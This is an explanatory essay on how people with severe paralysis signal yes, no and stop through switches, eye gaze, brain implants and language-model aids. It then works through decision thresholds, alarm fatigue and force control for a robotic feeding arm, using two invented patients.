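Ruth, another invented person, has motor neurone disease. She can no longer speak or lift her arms, but she follows every conversation around her, and she chose her own robotic feeding arm. She can still bend one finger. With a switch under that finger, she can tell the feeding arm to bring the next spoonful or keep it away, so nobody has to interpret her face. But the channel has to work reliably and the messages have to be hers, and both are harder to establish than they sound.

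### One small movement

A microswitch is a sensor that turns a small movement into a signal for a computer. *Technology-based intervention programs to promote stimulation control and communication in post-coma persons* (Lancioni, Bosco and colleagues, 2014) reviews 26 studies of these switches. The 52 participants had survived a coma with severe paralysis and little or no speech. Some were minimally conscious, showing only limited signs of awareness, and others were emerging or had emerged from that state. They worked the switches with an eyelid, a toe, a smile or a slight closing of the hand. One 41-year-old woman, injured in a car accident 15 years earlier, lay still except for occasional lip movements. Two optical sensors on her chin detected these movements, and each one played her 10 to 15 seconds of music or familiar voices. Her lip movements increased from about seven to about 15 per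 ten minutes. Lancioni's team carried out all 26 studies, so the results still need independent confirmation.

A movement that sets off a switch may only be a twitch. Researchers can check by removing the reward and seeing whether the person moves less. *Technology-aided programs for post-coma patients* (Lancioni, Singh and colleagues, 2014) reports that six minimally conscious people moved more when their movements played songs or film clips, less when the rewards stopped, and more again when they returned. One of them disliked anything touching his face, so the team tracked his eyelids with a camera a metre away. The changes in movement are good evidence that the movements depended on their results, but they don't show that anyone could have used them to refuse something.

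A second experiment in the same paper came closer. Its three participants, all in their fifties, had emerged from the minimally conscious state. To respond, one tapped a finger, one held an eyelid shut and one closed a hand. In each session, a computer presented five-second samples of 20 events. Seventeen were things the participants were thought to like, such as songs, relatives talking to them or having their face freshened, and three were distorted noises. If a participant responded within five or six seconds, the computer presented the event for 20 seconds. Otherwise, it moved on to the next sample. On average, the participants chose 10 or 11 of the 17 liked events and almost none of the noises. If their movements had been unrelated to the samples, they would have chosen about two of the three noises as well.

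But they declined by doing nothing, which is ambiguous. When one of them let a song go by, he may not have wanted it, or he may have dozed off or tried to move and failed. This ambiguity hardly matters when choosing a song, but a feeding arm has to leave the spoon where it is when the person doesn't respond, or it will feed someone who is asleep.

Switches can also give a person control without giving her a way to say no. In *A microswitch-aided program to enable people with extensive multiple disabilities*, Lancioni, Singh and colleagues (2022) gave ten people with profound intellectual disabilities and little or no sight two switches each. Both switches produced the same kind of reward, usually music, and neither meant anything like "not that". Having two switches let people use whichever movement was more comfortable that day, and half of them significantly increased their use of both.

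### Eyes and speaking devices

Some people can answer with their eyes, without equipment. *Comparison of tactile, auditory, and visual modality for brain-computer interface use* describes a 46-year-old Italian woman who had been locked in since a brainstem stroke seven years earlier, fully attentive but able to communicate reliably only by moving her eyes up and down. Her partner suggests letters or statements, and she looks up to agree or down to disagree. This gives her an explicit no, but she can only answer what somebody thinks to ask, and only while that person is watching.

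An eye tracker works without a partner. A camera estimates where the person is looking on a screen, and the software usually selects whatever they look at for long enough. But people also use their eyes to read the screen. If the required time is short, the tracker selects words the person was only reading, and if it is long, the tracker excludes people like the Italian woman, who could hold her gaze for only a few seconds.

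A speech-generating device says a word or sentence aloud when its user selects it. *Enabling people with intellectual and other disabilities to make verbal requests* (Lancioni, Singh and colleagues, 2023) describes six adults, three of them blind, who touched cardboard chips to a smartphone, which spoke the matching request. They made between 4.5 and 10 requests per 20-minute session with the chips, compared with at most about 1.5 without them, all by gesture. Part of the advantage is that a carer can hear a voice even when her back is turned.

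### Ten questions with known answers

Before anyone relies on Ruth's switch, they can ask her questions they already know the answers to, such as whether her name is Ruth or whether she is in Portugal. Half the correct answers should be yes and half no, in random order, because a switch stuck on yes could otherwise score well. Whoever records her answers shouldn't know the questions, because it is easy to think you saw a finger move when you expected it to.

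If the switch responds at random, each answer has a one in two chance of being right. Ten answers can come out in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely patterns. One of these has all ten right and ten have exactly nine right, so the probability of nine or more by luck is

(1 + 10) / 1,024 = 11/1,024, or about 1.1%.

That is reassuring if Ruth passes the first time, but much less so if her family repeats the test every afternoon until she passes. Over 20 afternoons, random switch presses would have about a 19% chance of passing at least once, so reports of success need to include the failed attempts.

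People whose channel works only fairly well will also often fail the test. Someone whose answers come through correctly 70% of the time would get nine or more right in only about 15% of tests. With 50 questions and a pass mark of 33, she would pass about 78% of the time, while a switch triggered at random would pass only 1.6% of the time. But 50 questions may exhaust her, which would lower her score.

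Someone who fails may have been asleep, forgotten the answer or misheard the question, so failure doesn't show that the person lacks awareness. *The challenge of controlling an auditory BCI* (2024) cites findings that non-expert teams may wrongly diagnose up to 40% of minimally conscious patients as being in a vegetative state, with no awareness. Someone who passes by knowing her own name may still not understand a decision about surgery.

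### Asking five times

An unreliable channel can sometimes be improved by repetition. Suppose that Ruth's answers come through correctly 70% of the time. Her carer asks whether she wants lunch five times and goes with the majority, which is right if three, four or five of the answers are:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.17 = 0.84.

Combining the five unreliable answers gives a single answer that is right about 84% of the time if the errors are independent, meaning that a mistake on one answer does not make a mistake on another more likely.

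In practice, repeated answers often aren't independent. If Ruth misheard "lunch" as "a wash", she will probably give the wrong answer all five times. A sensor that has slipped will stay slipped. Or suppose her channel is 80% accurate on two days out of three and no better than chance on the third. Its average accuracy is still 70%, but the majority of five answers is now right about 79% of the time. On the bad days, asking five times doesn't improve accuracy.

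If Ruth says no and her carer keeps asking, she may reasonably conclude that no was the wrong answer. It helps to tell her beforehand why the carer will repeat the question. It also helps to reverse the question, from "do you want to go on?" to "do you want to stop?", which shows whether the switch is biased towards yes.

### Brain signals after complete paralysis

People with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), the most common form of motor neurone disease, can eventually lose even their eye movements. In this completely locked-in state, the only way left to communicate deliberately is through a brain–computer interface, which records brain activity and converts it into commands.

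In 2017, Chaudhary, Birbaumer and others reported that four completely locked-in patients could answer yes or no. They shone near-infrared light into the head to measure changes in blood oxygen, and reported accuracies above 70%. Spüler (2019), in *Questioning the evidence for BCI-based communication in the complete locked-in state*, reanalysed their published data and got an accuracy of 49.4%, with performance no better than chance on any of 42 days. He also found that their statistical test treated the 20 channels recorded from each head as independent, though the channels largely rise and fall together, so it counted much of the same evidence repeatedly. When he shuffled the yes and no labels at random ten times, their method found a "significant" difference every time.

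The journal withdrew the study that December. According to its notice, *Retraction* (2019), investigations by the University of Tübingen and the German Research Foundation had found scientific misconduct. The researchers stood by their data and conclusions and said they would challenge the findings in court.

Spüler concluded that there was no sound evidence of communication in the completely locked-in state. He also dismissed another team's claim because its results came from ten trials and were not better than chance. He did not discuss *Long-term use of a neural prosthesis in progressive paralysis* (2018), in which three people with late-stage ALS controlled an interface by attending to flickering lights, with a median accuracy of 83.3% over 27 months. One of them became completely locked in during that time and could still answer yes/no questions. This is a single case, and the method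 relies on the person's sight.

The most detailed evidence comes from *Spelling interface using intracortical signals in a completely locked-in patient* (Chaudhary, Vlachos and colleagues, 2022), a study of one man whose surgeons placed two small electrode arrays in his motor cortex. Two of the researchers also worked on the retracted study, which is a reason to want replication. But the evidence differs from that study's because the patient produced sentences that nobody had suggested to him.

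At first the team asked him questions with known answers, but his brain activity showed no usable difference between yes and no. After 86 days they switched to a method in which a computer turned the firing rate of selected neurons into a tone, and he learned to raise its pitch for yes and lower it for no. Each day he had to match high and low target tones, usually with at least 80% success, before choosing letters. In the test blocks before spelling, he got 86.6% of 5,700 trials right.

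He tried to spell on 107 days and produced intelligible text on 44 of them, at about one character a minute. Much of it concerned his care. In one message he refused a shirt for the night but asked for socks, which would take many yes/no questions to establish. He also asked for a beer and for his head to be kept straight.

His accuracy on the tone test only weakly predicted how intelligible his spelling would be, with a correlation of 0.28. His performance also varied a lot within a day, so the team had to keep recalibrating. *Brain Function, Learning, and Role of Feedback in Complete Paralysis* (2024) explains that, as a safeguard, he had to make each selection twice, once to pick it and once to confirm it. If about 13% of answers are wrong and the errors are independent, fewer than 2% of selections would be wrong at both steps, though that share would be much higher when his accuracy dropped.

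### Implants in 2025 and 2026

People who can still move a little have had far better results. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (2026) describes a man with ALS, paralysed and with severely slurred speech, who used an implant at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years without researchers present. He produced 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words a minute, and kept a full-time job. This doesn't show that the implant would work for people who are completely locked in, because he could still attempt to speak and could tell the researchers when the system was wrong as they trained and tested it.

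Attempting to speak is tiring, so some users prefer to imagine the words. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025) decoded imagined sentences from three people with paralysis in real time. With a 50-word vocabulary, the system got between 14% and 33% of the words wrong. With a 125,000-word vocabulary, which two of the participants tried, the error rate was between 26% and 54%. At those rates, a system could easily miss the "not" in "not now".

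The same experiments raised the question of whether an implant might pick up thoughts its user meant to keep private. *Recommendations for promoting user agency in the design of speech neuroprostheses* (2023) had offered some reassurance, because earlier evidence suggested that imagined speech produced only weak activity in the brain areas that control speaking. Kunz and her co-authors found this activity weaker than that of attempted speech but still robust. When two participants counted coloured shapes without being told to say the numbers in their heads, a decoder picked up numbers that tended to rise as they counted. The team could not recover intelligible sentences from free thought.

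Researchers tried two protections. The first trained the decoder to treat imagined speech as silence and respond only to attempted speech. It worked well on recorded data, but they had not yet tested it live. The second was a lock that opened when the user imagined a keyword. In live tests with one woman, the system was right 98.75% of the time about whether she had imagined the keyword.

Sankaran and Chiong (2026), in *Speech Restoration & Mental Surveillance as Conflicting Ethical Concerns*, propose distinguishing two kinds of decoding. *Two Kinds of Mental Privacy* (2026), a commentary on their article, explains that signals tied to a deliberate attempt to speak carry a fairly modest risk of surveillance, while signals for meaning carry a much greater one because they are active whether or not the person wants to communicate. The distinction is useful, but the inner-speech results suggest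 that it won't protect anyone by itself, since unspoken words also show up in the motor areas.

An implant can also pick up words that the user only hears. In one of Kunz's participants, a classifier identified which of seven words she was listening to 92% of the time. According to Entrepreneur's *She Couldn’t Speak Until a Revolutionary Brain Implant*, the chief executive of Paradromics, a company testing a wireless implant, said in September 2026 that the device could detect words whether its first patient tried to say them, imagined them or just listened to them. If that holds up, a carer who asks "yes or no?" beside the bed could conceivably make the device register an answer. A known-answer test for such an implant should include people saying the wrong answer aloud.

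### Whose message is it?

In facilitated communication, a facilitator supports a disabled person's hand or arm while the person types or points at letters. In the early 1990s, people thought to have severe intellectual disabilities began to produce fluent sentences this way, but it was unclear whether they or their facilitators were writing them.

A known-answer test can show who is writing the messages if the facilitator doesn't know the answer. In *An Experimental Assessment of Facilitated Communication*, Wheeler, Jacobson and colleagues (1993) showed pictures to 12 people with autism and their facilitators, then asked each disabled person to type what was in their picture. Sometimes the facilitator saw the same picture and sometimes a different one. The typing was correct only when both had seen the same picture. When the pictures differed, it sometimes named the one that only the facilitator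 had seen. Schlosser, Balandin and colleagues (2014) reviewed the controlled research in *Facilitated Communication and Authorship* and concluded that the facilitators had written the messages. Most facilitators probably didn't know they were steering the typing.

Defenders reply that such tests are hostile and unfamiliar, and that anxiety or trouble finding words can make a competent person fail. They cite *Investigation of Authorship in Facilitated Communication* (Cardinal, Hanson and Wakeham, 1996), which reported that after weeks of practice, some students could pass on words their facilitators had not seen. *Eye-tracking reveals agency in assisted autistic communication* (Jaswal, Wayne and Golino, 2020) studied nine autistic people who pointed to letters on a board held by an assistant. They usually looked at a letter about half a second before pointing to it, which the researchers thought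 was hard to explain by cues from the assistant.

Anxiety could explain a blank or a wrong word, but not why the wrong word was so often the facilitator's. The eye-tracking is more interesting, but the assistant held the board and could hear the questions, and the study did not include the obvious test of asking for something the assistant didn't know. Until somebody passes that test, a yes or no obtained through a facilitator shouldn't count as the disabled person's own. She may still have plenty to say, and she needs a way to say it without anyone's hand on hers.

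### When a language model finishes the sentence

Software that completes a user's message can also attribute words to her that she didn't choose, though there are much better reasons to use it. At one character a minute, "please move my left arm" takes over 20 minutes. The man with the tone speller asked the team to turn on word recognition. *Using large language models to accelerate communication for eye gaze typing users with ALS* (Cai, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that expands heavily abbreviated text into full sentences. Two people with ALS wrote 29% to 60% faster with it than before.

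Suppose Ruth's aid lets her type only the first letter of each word and then suggests full sentences. She types "i d w i", which could mean "I do want it" or "I don't want it". If her carer has just announced her favourite soup, a model that uses context will probably list "I do want it" first. Ruth can look for the other sentence, but refusing then takes her more effort than agreeing, and on a tired day the extra effort may determine her answer.

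Rephrasing can do similar damage. If she types "no" and the aid says "No thank you, maybe later," the aid has turned her refusal into a postponement, and the carer will reasonably come back in ten minutes.

In the inner-speech experiments, the decoded text depended on the language model as well as on what the person was thinking. To analyse the counting task, Kunz and her co-authors first used a model that could output only numbers. Because it would have produced numbers even from unrelated thoughts, they compared the results with sentences that had nothing to do with counting. When they put the same kind of brain activity through a general model with a large vocabulary, it produced an average of only 0.45 numbers per trial for one participant and two for the other.

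Not all users object to this. In *Why So Serious?* (Weinberg, Kadoma and colleagues, 2025), five users of communication aids tried AI tools for making jokes in conversation. When timing mattered, they were willing to give up some control over the wording for speed. That is sensible for a joke, which depends on timing and does little harm if the wording is slightly wrong. A mistake in a refusal of medication could do more harm, so the same person might well want the software to help with jokes but not with refusals.

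A language model has some advantages over a facilitator. Its developer can record exactly what the user typed and what the model added, and the user can reject its suggestions or switch it off. The man with the home implant rated 92% of his own sentences as at least mostly correct. More than 14,000 sentences did not get that rating, and a mostly correct sentence can still be missing the word "not".

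The picture test also works quite well here. A tester could privately give Ruth messages to convey, some likely in context and some unlikely, such as turning down cake on her birthday. The tester would then compare how often the aid produces each kind correctly and how many movements each takes. If refusals come out less accurately or take more effort, the aid is biased towards yes, even if it sounds fluent. A simple precaution is to have Ruth choose "do" or "don't" herself and let the software fill in the rest, so that the model never predicts whether a sentence is negative.

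### No, stop and none of these

A sensible design rule is to give every channel an easy way to say "no", "stop" and "none of these". "No" answers a question, while "stop" interrupts something already happening, whether or not anyone has asked. "None of these" rejects every option on the menu. If Ruth's screen offers only potato or pasta, anything she selects will look like a request for lunch, even if she wants neither.

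Many existing devices fall short of this. The six adults with the talking smartphone each had nine chips, all for making requests. In Lancioni's 2014 review, some participants had a radio with ten stations. Each press moved it to the next station, and it turned off only after the tenth, so someone who wanted silence during the first station had to press ten times. Participants did turn it off, after nearly half an hour on average. A later programme by the same team was better because one press stopped a song or video at any point.

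People with only one reliable movement are the hardest to provide for, because the same press has to mean different things at different times. It might mean "more" just after a song ends and "stop" while one is playing, so pressing a second too early can get the opposite of what the person wanted. Holding a signal for longer can give it a second meaning. *Implanted brain-computer interface functionality during nighttime in late-stage amyotrophic lateral sclerosis* (2026) describes a woman who clicks by briefly attempting to tap her fingers. If she keeps trying for more than 7.6 seconds, a window opens that lets her quickly call a carer, whatever else is on the screen. This is a good way to get help at night, but it is far too slow for refusing food when the spoon is already touching her lips.

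Extra options also take time. If a screen highlights eight choices for two seconds each, the last one lights up after 14 seconds, so "no" and "stop" should come first. Privacy safeguards can also delay a refusal. A keyword lock keeps the system from speaking stray thoughts aloud, but the user has to unlock the system before she can tell it to stop. A designer could exempt "stop" from the lock and accept that the arm will sometimes halt because she heard the word on television.

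The means of refusing also has to stay within reach. Lancioni, Singh and colleagues (2024) argue in *Possible assistive technology solutions* that a device that makes up for missing speech or movement will usually be needed permanently, because the disability is permanent. But staff may unclip a switch to keep it dry in the bath or put a tablet away during dressing. Ruth then has no way to object during some of her most intimate care, unless somebody has already agreed another signal with her.

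## What should a system do when it is unsure whether someone is refusing?

If a feeding arm estimates the probability that Anna is refusing at 0.65, it must still either pause or continue. It could mistakenly pause when she wants the food or continue when she is refusing. Most people would think the second mistake worse. The worse it is compared with the first, the less sure the arm should need to be that she is refusing before it stops.

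### The stopping rule

Let p be the probability that Anna is refusing, C_pause the cost of a needless pause, and C_override the cost of continuing against a refusal. If the arm stops, it makes a mistake only if she wanted the food, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_pause. If it continues, the expected cost is p × C_override. Stopping is better when

(1 − p) × C_pause < p × C_override,

which rearranges to

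p > C_pause / (C_pause + C_override).

An assistive arm can make two mistakes when it is unsure whether someone is refusing. It can continue when they are refusing, or stop when they are not. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the arm should stop once a refusal is more likely than not. If continuing through a refusal is nine times as bad as stopping unnecessarily, it should stop once the probability of a refusal reaches one in ten.

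Doctors use the same reasoning to decide whether to treat someone who may not have the disease. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the treatment threshold as 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a person who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating a person who doesn't. For the feeding arm, B is the harm it avoids by stopping for a real refusal and H is the harm of a needless pause, so the two formulas are identical.

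They also warn against counting the same harm in both the probability and the costs. A designer could easily make a similar mistake. If carers label every doubtful clip "refusing" to be on the safe side, the recogniser will overestimate the probability of refusal, and a low threshold will then add the same caution again.

### Two hundred spoonfuls

In an invented example, the arm offers Anna 200 spoonfuls over five lunches, and she refuses 20 of them. Its detector has a sensitivity, or recall, of 85%, so it detects 17 of the 20 refusals. Its specificity is 90%, so it gives no alarm for 162 of the 180 spoonfuls she wants.

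| | Anna is refusing | Anna wants the food | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 17 | 18 | 35 |
| No alarm | 3 | 162 | 165 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

Only 17 of the 35 alarms (49%) are right, even though the detector is fairly accurate, because she wants nine times as many spoonfuls as she refuses. Wrongly flagging 10% of the wanted spoonfuls therefore produces slightly more alarms than correctly flagging 85% of the refused ones. When there is no alarm, the chance that she is refusing is 3 in 165, or 1.8%.

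If continuing against a refusal is 19 times as bad as a needless pause, the arm should pause whenever the probability of refusal is above 1 / (1 + 19), or 5%. It should therefore stop on every alarm, even though slightly more than half are false, and continue otherwise. Without a detector, it could use only the base rate of 10%, which is above 5%, so it should ask before each spoonful.

If a needless pause counts as 1 unit of harm and a missed refusal as 19, the arm with the detector causes 18 units through false alarms and 3 × 19 = 57 through missed refusals, or 75 in total. Pausing before every spoonful would cause 180 units, and never pausing would cause 380.

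With this detector, stopping on alarms and continuing otherwise is the best policy for any ratio between about 1.1 and 54. So two people who disagree about whether an unwanted spoonful is five or fifty times as bad as a needless pause should still program the arm the same way.

### What would change the answer

Suppose Anna has a toothache one week and refuses 40% of her food. The detector is as accurate as before, but the chance that she is refusing when it gives no alarm is now 10%, so the arm should ask before every spoonful. In this example, the arm should start doing so once she refuses about a quarter of what it offers.

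The detector may also work less well for some people. For a resident who refuses by going still, its sensitivity might be only 30%. If he too refuses one spoonful in ten, the detector misses 14 of every 20 refusals, and when it raises no alarm there is still an 8% chance that he is refusing. The arm should ask him each time, but a care home that knew only the detector's average sensitivity would have no reason to set the arm up that way.

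Hospital monitor errors can be spread unevenly across patients. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every monitor alarm from 461 intensive care patients over 31 days and checked 12,671 arrhythmia alarms. One patient produced 45% of these because the electrical signal from their heart was weak in most of the leads.

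Someone who has just refused a spoonful is also more likely to refuse the next. After Anna turns one away, the chance that she refuses the next might be 60%, and it would still be 20% if the detector gave no alarm. Repeated offers give the detector more chances to miss a refusal. If she refuses five in a row and the detector's errors are independent, there is a 56% chance that it misses at least one.

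As with Ruth's repeated answers, though, the errors may not be independent, and glare from the sun could make the camera miss all five refusals. Each missed refusal means an unwanted spoonful, and three in a row at one lunch are probably worse than three spread over a week, because Anna may give up turning away. A second alarm would raise the probability that she is refusing from 49% to 89% if the two alarms were independent, but it might not raise it at all if the same glare caused both.

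Finally, evidence can build up over a few seconds. In one cardiac unit, Drew and colleagues counted 6,196 alarms for a change in the heart trace that can indicate poor blood supply. The change counts as a sign of poor supply only if it lasts at least a minute, but 80% of the alarms lasted less than 30 seconds. The researchers recommend letting hospitals set a delay before such alarms sound.

A head turn also becomes easier to interpret with time, because a glance at a bird is usually short. Under the invented scoring formula used earlier, the probability that Anna is refusing when she turns her head 40 degrees is 0.27 at first, 0.45 after one second, 0.65 after two and 0.80 after three. All are above 5%, so the arm should stop advancing the spoon at once and use the next few seconds to decide whether to take it away. Holding the spoon still for two seconds does little harm if she was only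 looking at the bird, whereas two more seconds of movement could bring it to her mouth.

### Between stopping and carrying on

Holding the spoon still disrupts a meal much less than putting it down for several minutes, but we have so far counted both pauses as equally disruptive. Pauker and Kassirer, who developed the medical threshold model, added a middle option in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). They calculated two thresholds. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower one, treats above the upper one, and orders a test before deciding if the case falls between them.

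A feeding arm can check whether Anna is refusing by asking her again. Suppose that asking does half as much harm as a needless pause and always gets the right answer. If p is the probability that she is refusing, the expected harm is 0.5 for asking, 19p for continuing and 1 − p for a full pause. The arm should continue when p is below 2.6%, ask when it is between 2.6% and 50%, and put the spoon down when it is above 50%. A single alarm puts p at 49%, just inside the range for asking. Real answers are sometimes wrong, which makes asking less useful and narrows that range.

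In *To Ask or Not To Ask*, Banerjee, Jenamani and colleagues (2024) built a feeding robot that works on a similar principle. It asks its user how to pick up a piece of food only when its uncertainty about the best method outweighs the predicted burden of the question. To model that burden, the researchers put questions to 14 people with mobility limitations, three occupational therapists simulating such limitations and 89 other people, often while they were busy with another task. The model accounts for the questions a person has already answered.

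They then tested the robot with 19 people, one of whom had a severe mobility limitation. It usually asked about the banana, which is soft and hard to pick up, and handled the carrot and melon by itself. Its success rate was 26% higher than a robot that never asked, and it increased workload 47% less than one that always asked.

The questions were about forks, though, and the users could answer aloud. In the simulations, when the burden model was based on people without mobility limitations, the robot asked about 87% of the foods and had an average success rate of 0.67. With a model based on the people with limitations and the therapists, it asked about 33% and its success rate fell to 0.34, hardly better than the 0.29 it achieved without asking at all. These are averages of only three runs, but a robot that asks tired people fewer questions will make more mistakes with them. If the mistake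 is a dropped piece of banana, that may be acceptable. If the mistake is feeding Anna against her will, the robot should respond to her tiredness by asking in an easier way or stopping for a while, not by going ahead without asking.

Anna may not understand a spoken question, so the arm could hold the spoon well back, where she can see it, and bring it closer only if she leans towards it.

Slowing down is even less disruptive, and it gives the detector more time. But the spoon still moves toward her mouth, and slowness won't help someone who freezes when frightened. Offering a choice, such as potato or yoghurt, can show whether she dislikes the food or has had enough lunch, provided she can also take neither. Waiting helps if she is still chewing, but otherwise the food gets cold and the system gains little information.

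A carer can look out of the window, feel whether the potato is too hot and notice that Anna is holding her jaw, but calling one is also the slowest option. Ali and Li (2020), in *Use of Notification and Communication Technology (Call Light Systems) in Nursing Homes*, timed staff responses to 201 calls from residents of an American nursing home. Responses averaged nine minutes, and around half took more than the five minutes that managers allowed. Most calls came before and after meals, and the longest waits were before dinner. In about 10% of cases staff came but asked the resident to wait, and in around 3% they forgot to come back. Ali and Li chose this home partly because residents and families had complained about slow responses, so other homes may do better.

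In the invented example, there are 35 alarms over five lunches, an average of seven per lunch. If each alarm called a carer who took nine minutes to arrive, Anna would wait an average of 63 minutes per lunch. The arm should therefore hold still and ask her first, then call someone if her answer remains unclear or she keeps refusing.

### The price of too many alarms

Alarm fatigue is the tendency to respond slowly or not at all to alarms after hearing many needless ones. Most of the evidence comes from hospitals. Drew and colleagues counted 187 audible alarms per bed per day in the intensive care units they studied, and 89% of the heart-rhythm alarms they checked were false.

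For *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (2015), Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 36 nurses in a children's hospital for 210 hours to find out whether needless alarms slow nurses down. On the general ward, 99% of alarms about a patient's condition needed no action. Nurses took an estimated 7.7 minutes to respond to a potentially critical alarm when the child's monitor had produced fewer than 30 needless alarms in the previous two hours, and 15.6 minutes when it had produced 80 or more.

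The median wait was similar, at 9.8 minutes in the quieter group and 8.3 in the noisiest, but the time by which nurses had responded to three-quarters of the alarms rose from 17.8 to 57.6 minutes. The main danger was that some alarms went unanswered for a very long time. The study was too small to adjust for workload, and nurses with the noisiest patients may have been busier.

A larger study from the same hospital, *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (Bonafide, Localio and Holmes, 2017), is more encouraging. Livernois's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* reports that only 50 of the study's 11,745 alarms needed action and that the average response took 10.4 minutes. But Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* reports that nurses responded to the alarms that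 did need action in under a minute on average, so they seem to have been good at guessing which alarms mattered.

Carers might learn to do the same with refusals, but they would need details about what happened. A message that Anna has turned away from four spoonfuls and is crying is easier to prioritise than a beep. The message also has to reach someone who will act on it. In the three homes described in *Implementing monitoring technologies in care homes for people with dementia*, each alarm went to wall units or pagers throughout the building, and staff often seem to have set off alarms by accident while giving care.

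*Assessment of nurses interventions in the Management of Clinical Alarms*, a study from a Kenyan hospital, quotes a rule of thumb that people respond to alarms about as often as they believe the alarms are right. If that held for Anna's carers, they would ignore about half of her 35 alarms, including eight or nine real refusals. If the arm keeps the spoon away until somebody comes, she misses food when they ignore an alarm. If a wristband sends the alarm while a carer is washing her and the carer ignores it, the washing continues against her refusal.

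A system can avoid over-calling. *The Effectiveness of a Wireless Modular Bed Absence Sensor Device* reports that a sensor for older hospital patients detected every bed exit, with a nuisance alarm rate of 32% and only 0.3 alarms per patient per day. But leaving a bed is much easier to detect than refusing a spoon. Adjusting the settings for each person can also help. One patient in Drew and colleagues' study had a heart rate just above the standard limit of 130, and the monitor produced an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days. A nurse could have raised the limit to 150.

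### Does caution leave people hungry?

With some designs, a low threshold would mean that people go without food, washing or medicine because the machine keeps stopping. In the invented example, an arm that ended lunch at the first alarm would let Anna eat only about five spoonfuls on average. That would be dangerous for people who are already malnourished, as many with feeding difficulties are.

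If the arm instead pauses for a minute after each alarm and then offers the food again, the seven alarms add seven minutes to lunch, and Anna can still eat every spoonful she wants. Much of the harm therefore comes from what the arm does after it stops, and a designer can reduce that harm without ignoring any alarms.

Defenders of the rule can also reply that C_pause may include the harm of missed care. Suppose Anna has been losing weight and a needless pause now does five times as much harm as before. The threshold rises from 5% to 21%. The arm still stops on alarms, but without a detector it would no longer ask before every spoonful. It would start to ignore alarms only if a needless pause became about 18 times as harmful. The harm from pausing can also vary with the task. One missed wash does little harm, but some medicines can't wait long, and a hoist carrying someone can't safely stop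 just anywhere.

The arithmetic in this reply works, but it can create a feedback loop. Each time Anna refuses, she eats less. If the software raises C_pause as her intake falls, the threshold rises too, and after enough refusals the arm will stop responding to them. It would be better to respond to the growing harm from missed food by taking other steps sooner, such as offering different food or calling the carer, while leaving the threshold for putting a spoon in her mouth unchanged.

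The objection may also be to the formula's assumption that nothing is lost by stopping for a real refusal. Someone who thinks Anna should eat even when she is certainly refusing rejects that assumption. A better detector would not settle the disagreement, because it is about how much authority her refusal has. The threshold deals only with doubt about whether she is refusing.

### Who should set the ratio?

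In medicine, the answer explicitly depends on someone's values. Djulbegovic and colleagues include a number for how heavily a person weighs the harms of treatment against those of the disease. Doubling that number doubles the probability of disease at which the person should accept treatment. Sinclair, Cook and colleagues likewise conclude in the *Journal of Clinical Epidemiology* that clinicians' and patients' values determine when treatment is justified.

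Ruth chose her own feeding arm and can stop it with a finger switch, so she can set the ratio herself, and nobody else has a good reason to make the arm more cautious than she wants. She may find constant questions more annoying than an occasional unwanted spoonful and choose a ratio of five, which would put her threshold at 17%. If she too refused one spoonful in ten, the arm could keep going without asking each time.

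Anna can't do this, and the people around her have different interests. Pauses take up the care home's staff time, while any harm from an override falls on Anna. A manufacturer will probably hear more complaints about a slow arm than about one that ignores a woman who can't complain. Her family may worry most about her weight. De Sanctis, Inverardi and Pelliccione (2024), in *Engineering Digital Systems for Humanity*, propose that patients, or operators supporting them, should be able to set their risk and benefit preferences in a care robot. They also want robots to recognise reluctance and distress and hand control to a human. These proposals for future engineering don't cover what should happen when a supporter's preferences differ from the patient's.

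It would be reasonable for someone who knows Anna, and who doesn't save money or time from fewer pauses, to set the ratio with advice from a clinician about her nutrition. They could start by asking how many needless pauses are worth accepting to spare her one spoonful against her will. Carers would still adjust the detector to her habits, such as sitting with her head towards the window, because those habits are a matter of fact. But carers on a short-staffed shift shouldn't be able to lower the ratio to get through lunch faster, and the arm should record who changed it and when. A court may also set a rule for cases of serious doubt, and no chosen ratio can override that rule.

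## How should a robot in physical contact respond to resistance?

Anna can also refuse with her hands. If she pushes the feeding arm away, sensors in its joints can measure the force, and its controller has to respond within a fraction of a second. A push is less ambiguous than a head turn, which could mean she is looking at a bird. But some of the usual responses to a push would still bring the spoon back to her mouth.

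### Three responses to a push

The robot can treat the push as a disturbance, like a gust of wind, and correct for it. The motors then apply more force until the arm is back on its planned path. This is useful for a machine that has to drill a straight hole, but here it means the robot pushes back against Anna.

It can also yield and then resume. The most common way to do this is impedance control, which makes the arm behave as if a spring and a shock absorber connected it to its planned path. In a simple version, the controller applies

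force = K × (planned position − actual position) + B × (planned speed − actual speed),

where K is the stiffness of the spring and B the strength of the damping. If K is 100 newtons per metre and Anna pushes steadily with 10 newtons, about the weight of a litre of water, the arm settles 10 centimetres from its path. When she lets go, the spring pulls it back. This is much safer than a rigid arm, but her refusal lasts only as long as her strength does.

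The third response is to treat the push as communication. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, argue that people often push a robot on purpose, because it is doing something wrong. The robot should therefore use the push to change what it does after the person lets go.

### Working out what a push means

Losey and colleagues assume the person has an objective the robot cannot observe. They represent it as a set of weights, one for each feature of the robot's movement, such as its height above the table or the tilt of a cup. The robot starts with a guess at these weights, plans the path that scores best under them, and treats a push as evidence that the guess is wrong.

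Suppose there is only one unknown weight, θ, for how much Anna cares about the spoon's distance from her face. The feature Φ is that distance, averaged over the path and scaled from 0 to 1. The planned path has Φ = 0.2. When she pushes, the software bends the path smoothly around the point she moved to estimate the path she would have preferred. Suppose this estimated path has Φ = 0.5.

The model assumes that people usually push towards paths they like better, though not always, and that they avoid needless effort. In its simplified form, the probability of the push is roughly proportional to

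e^(θ × (0.5 − 0.2) − effort).

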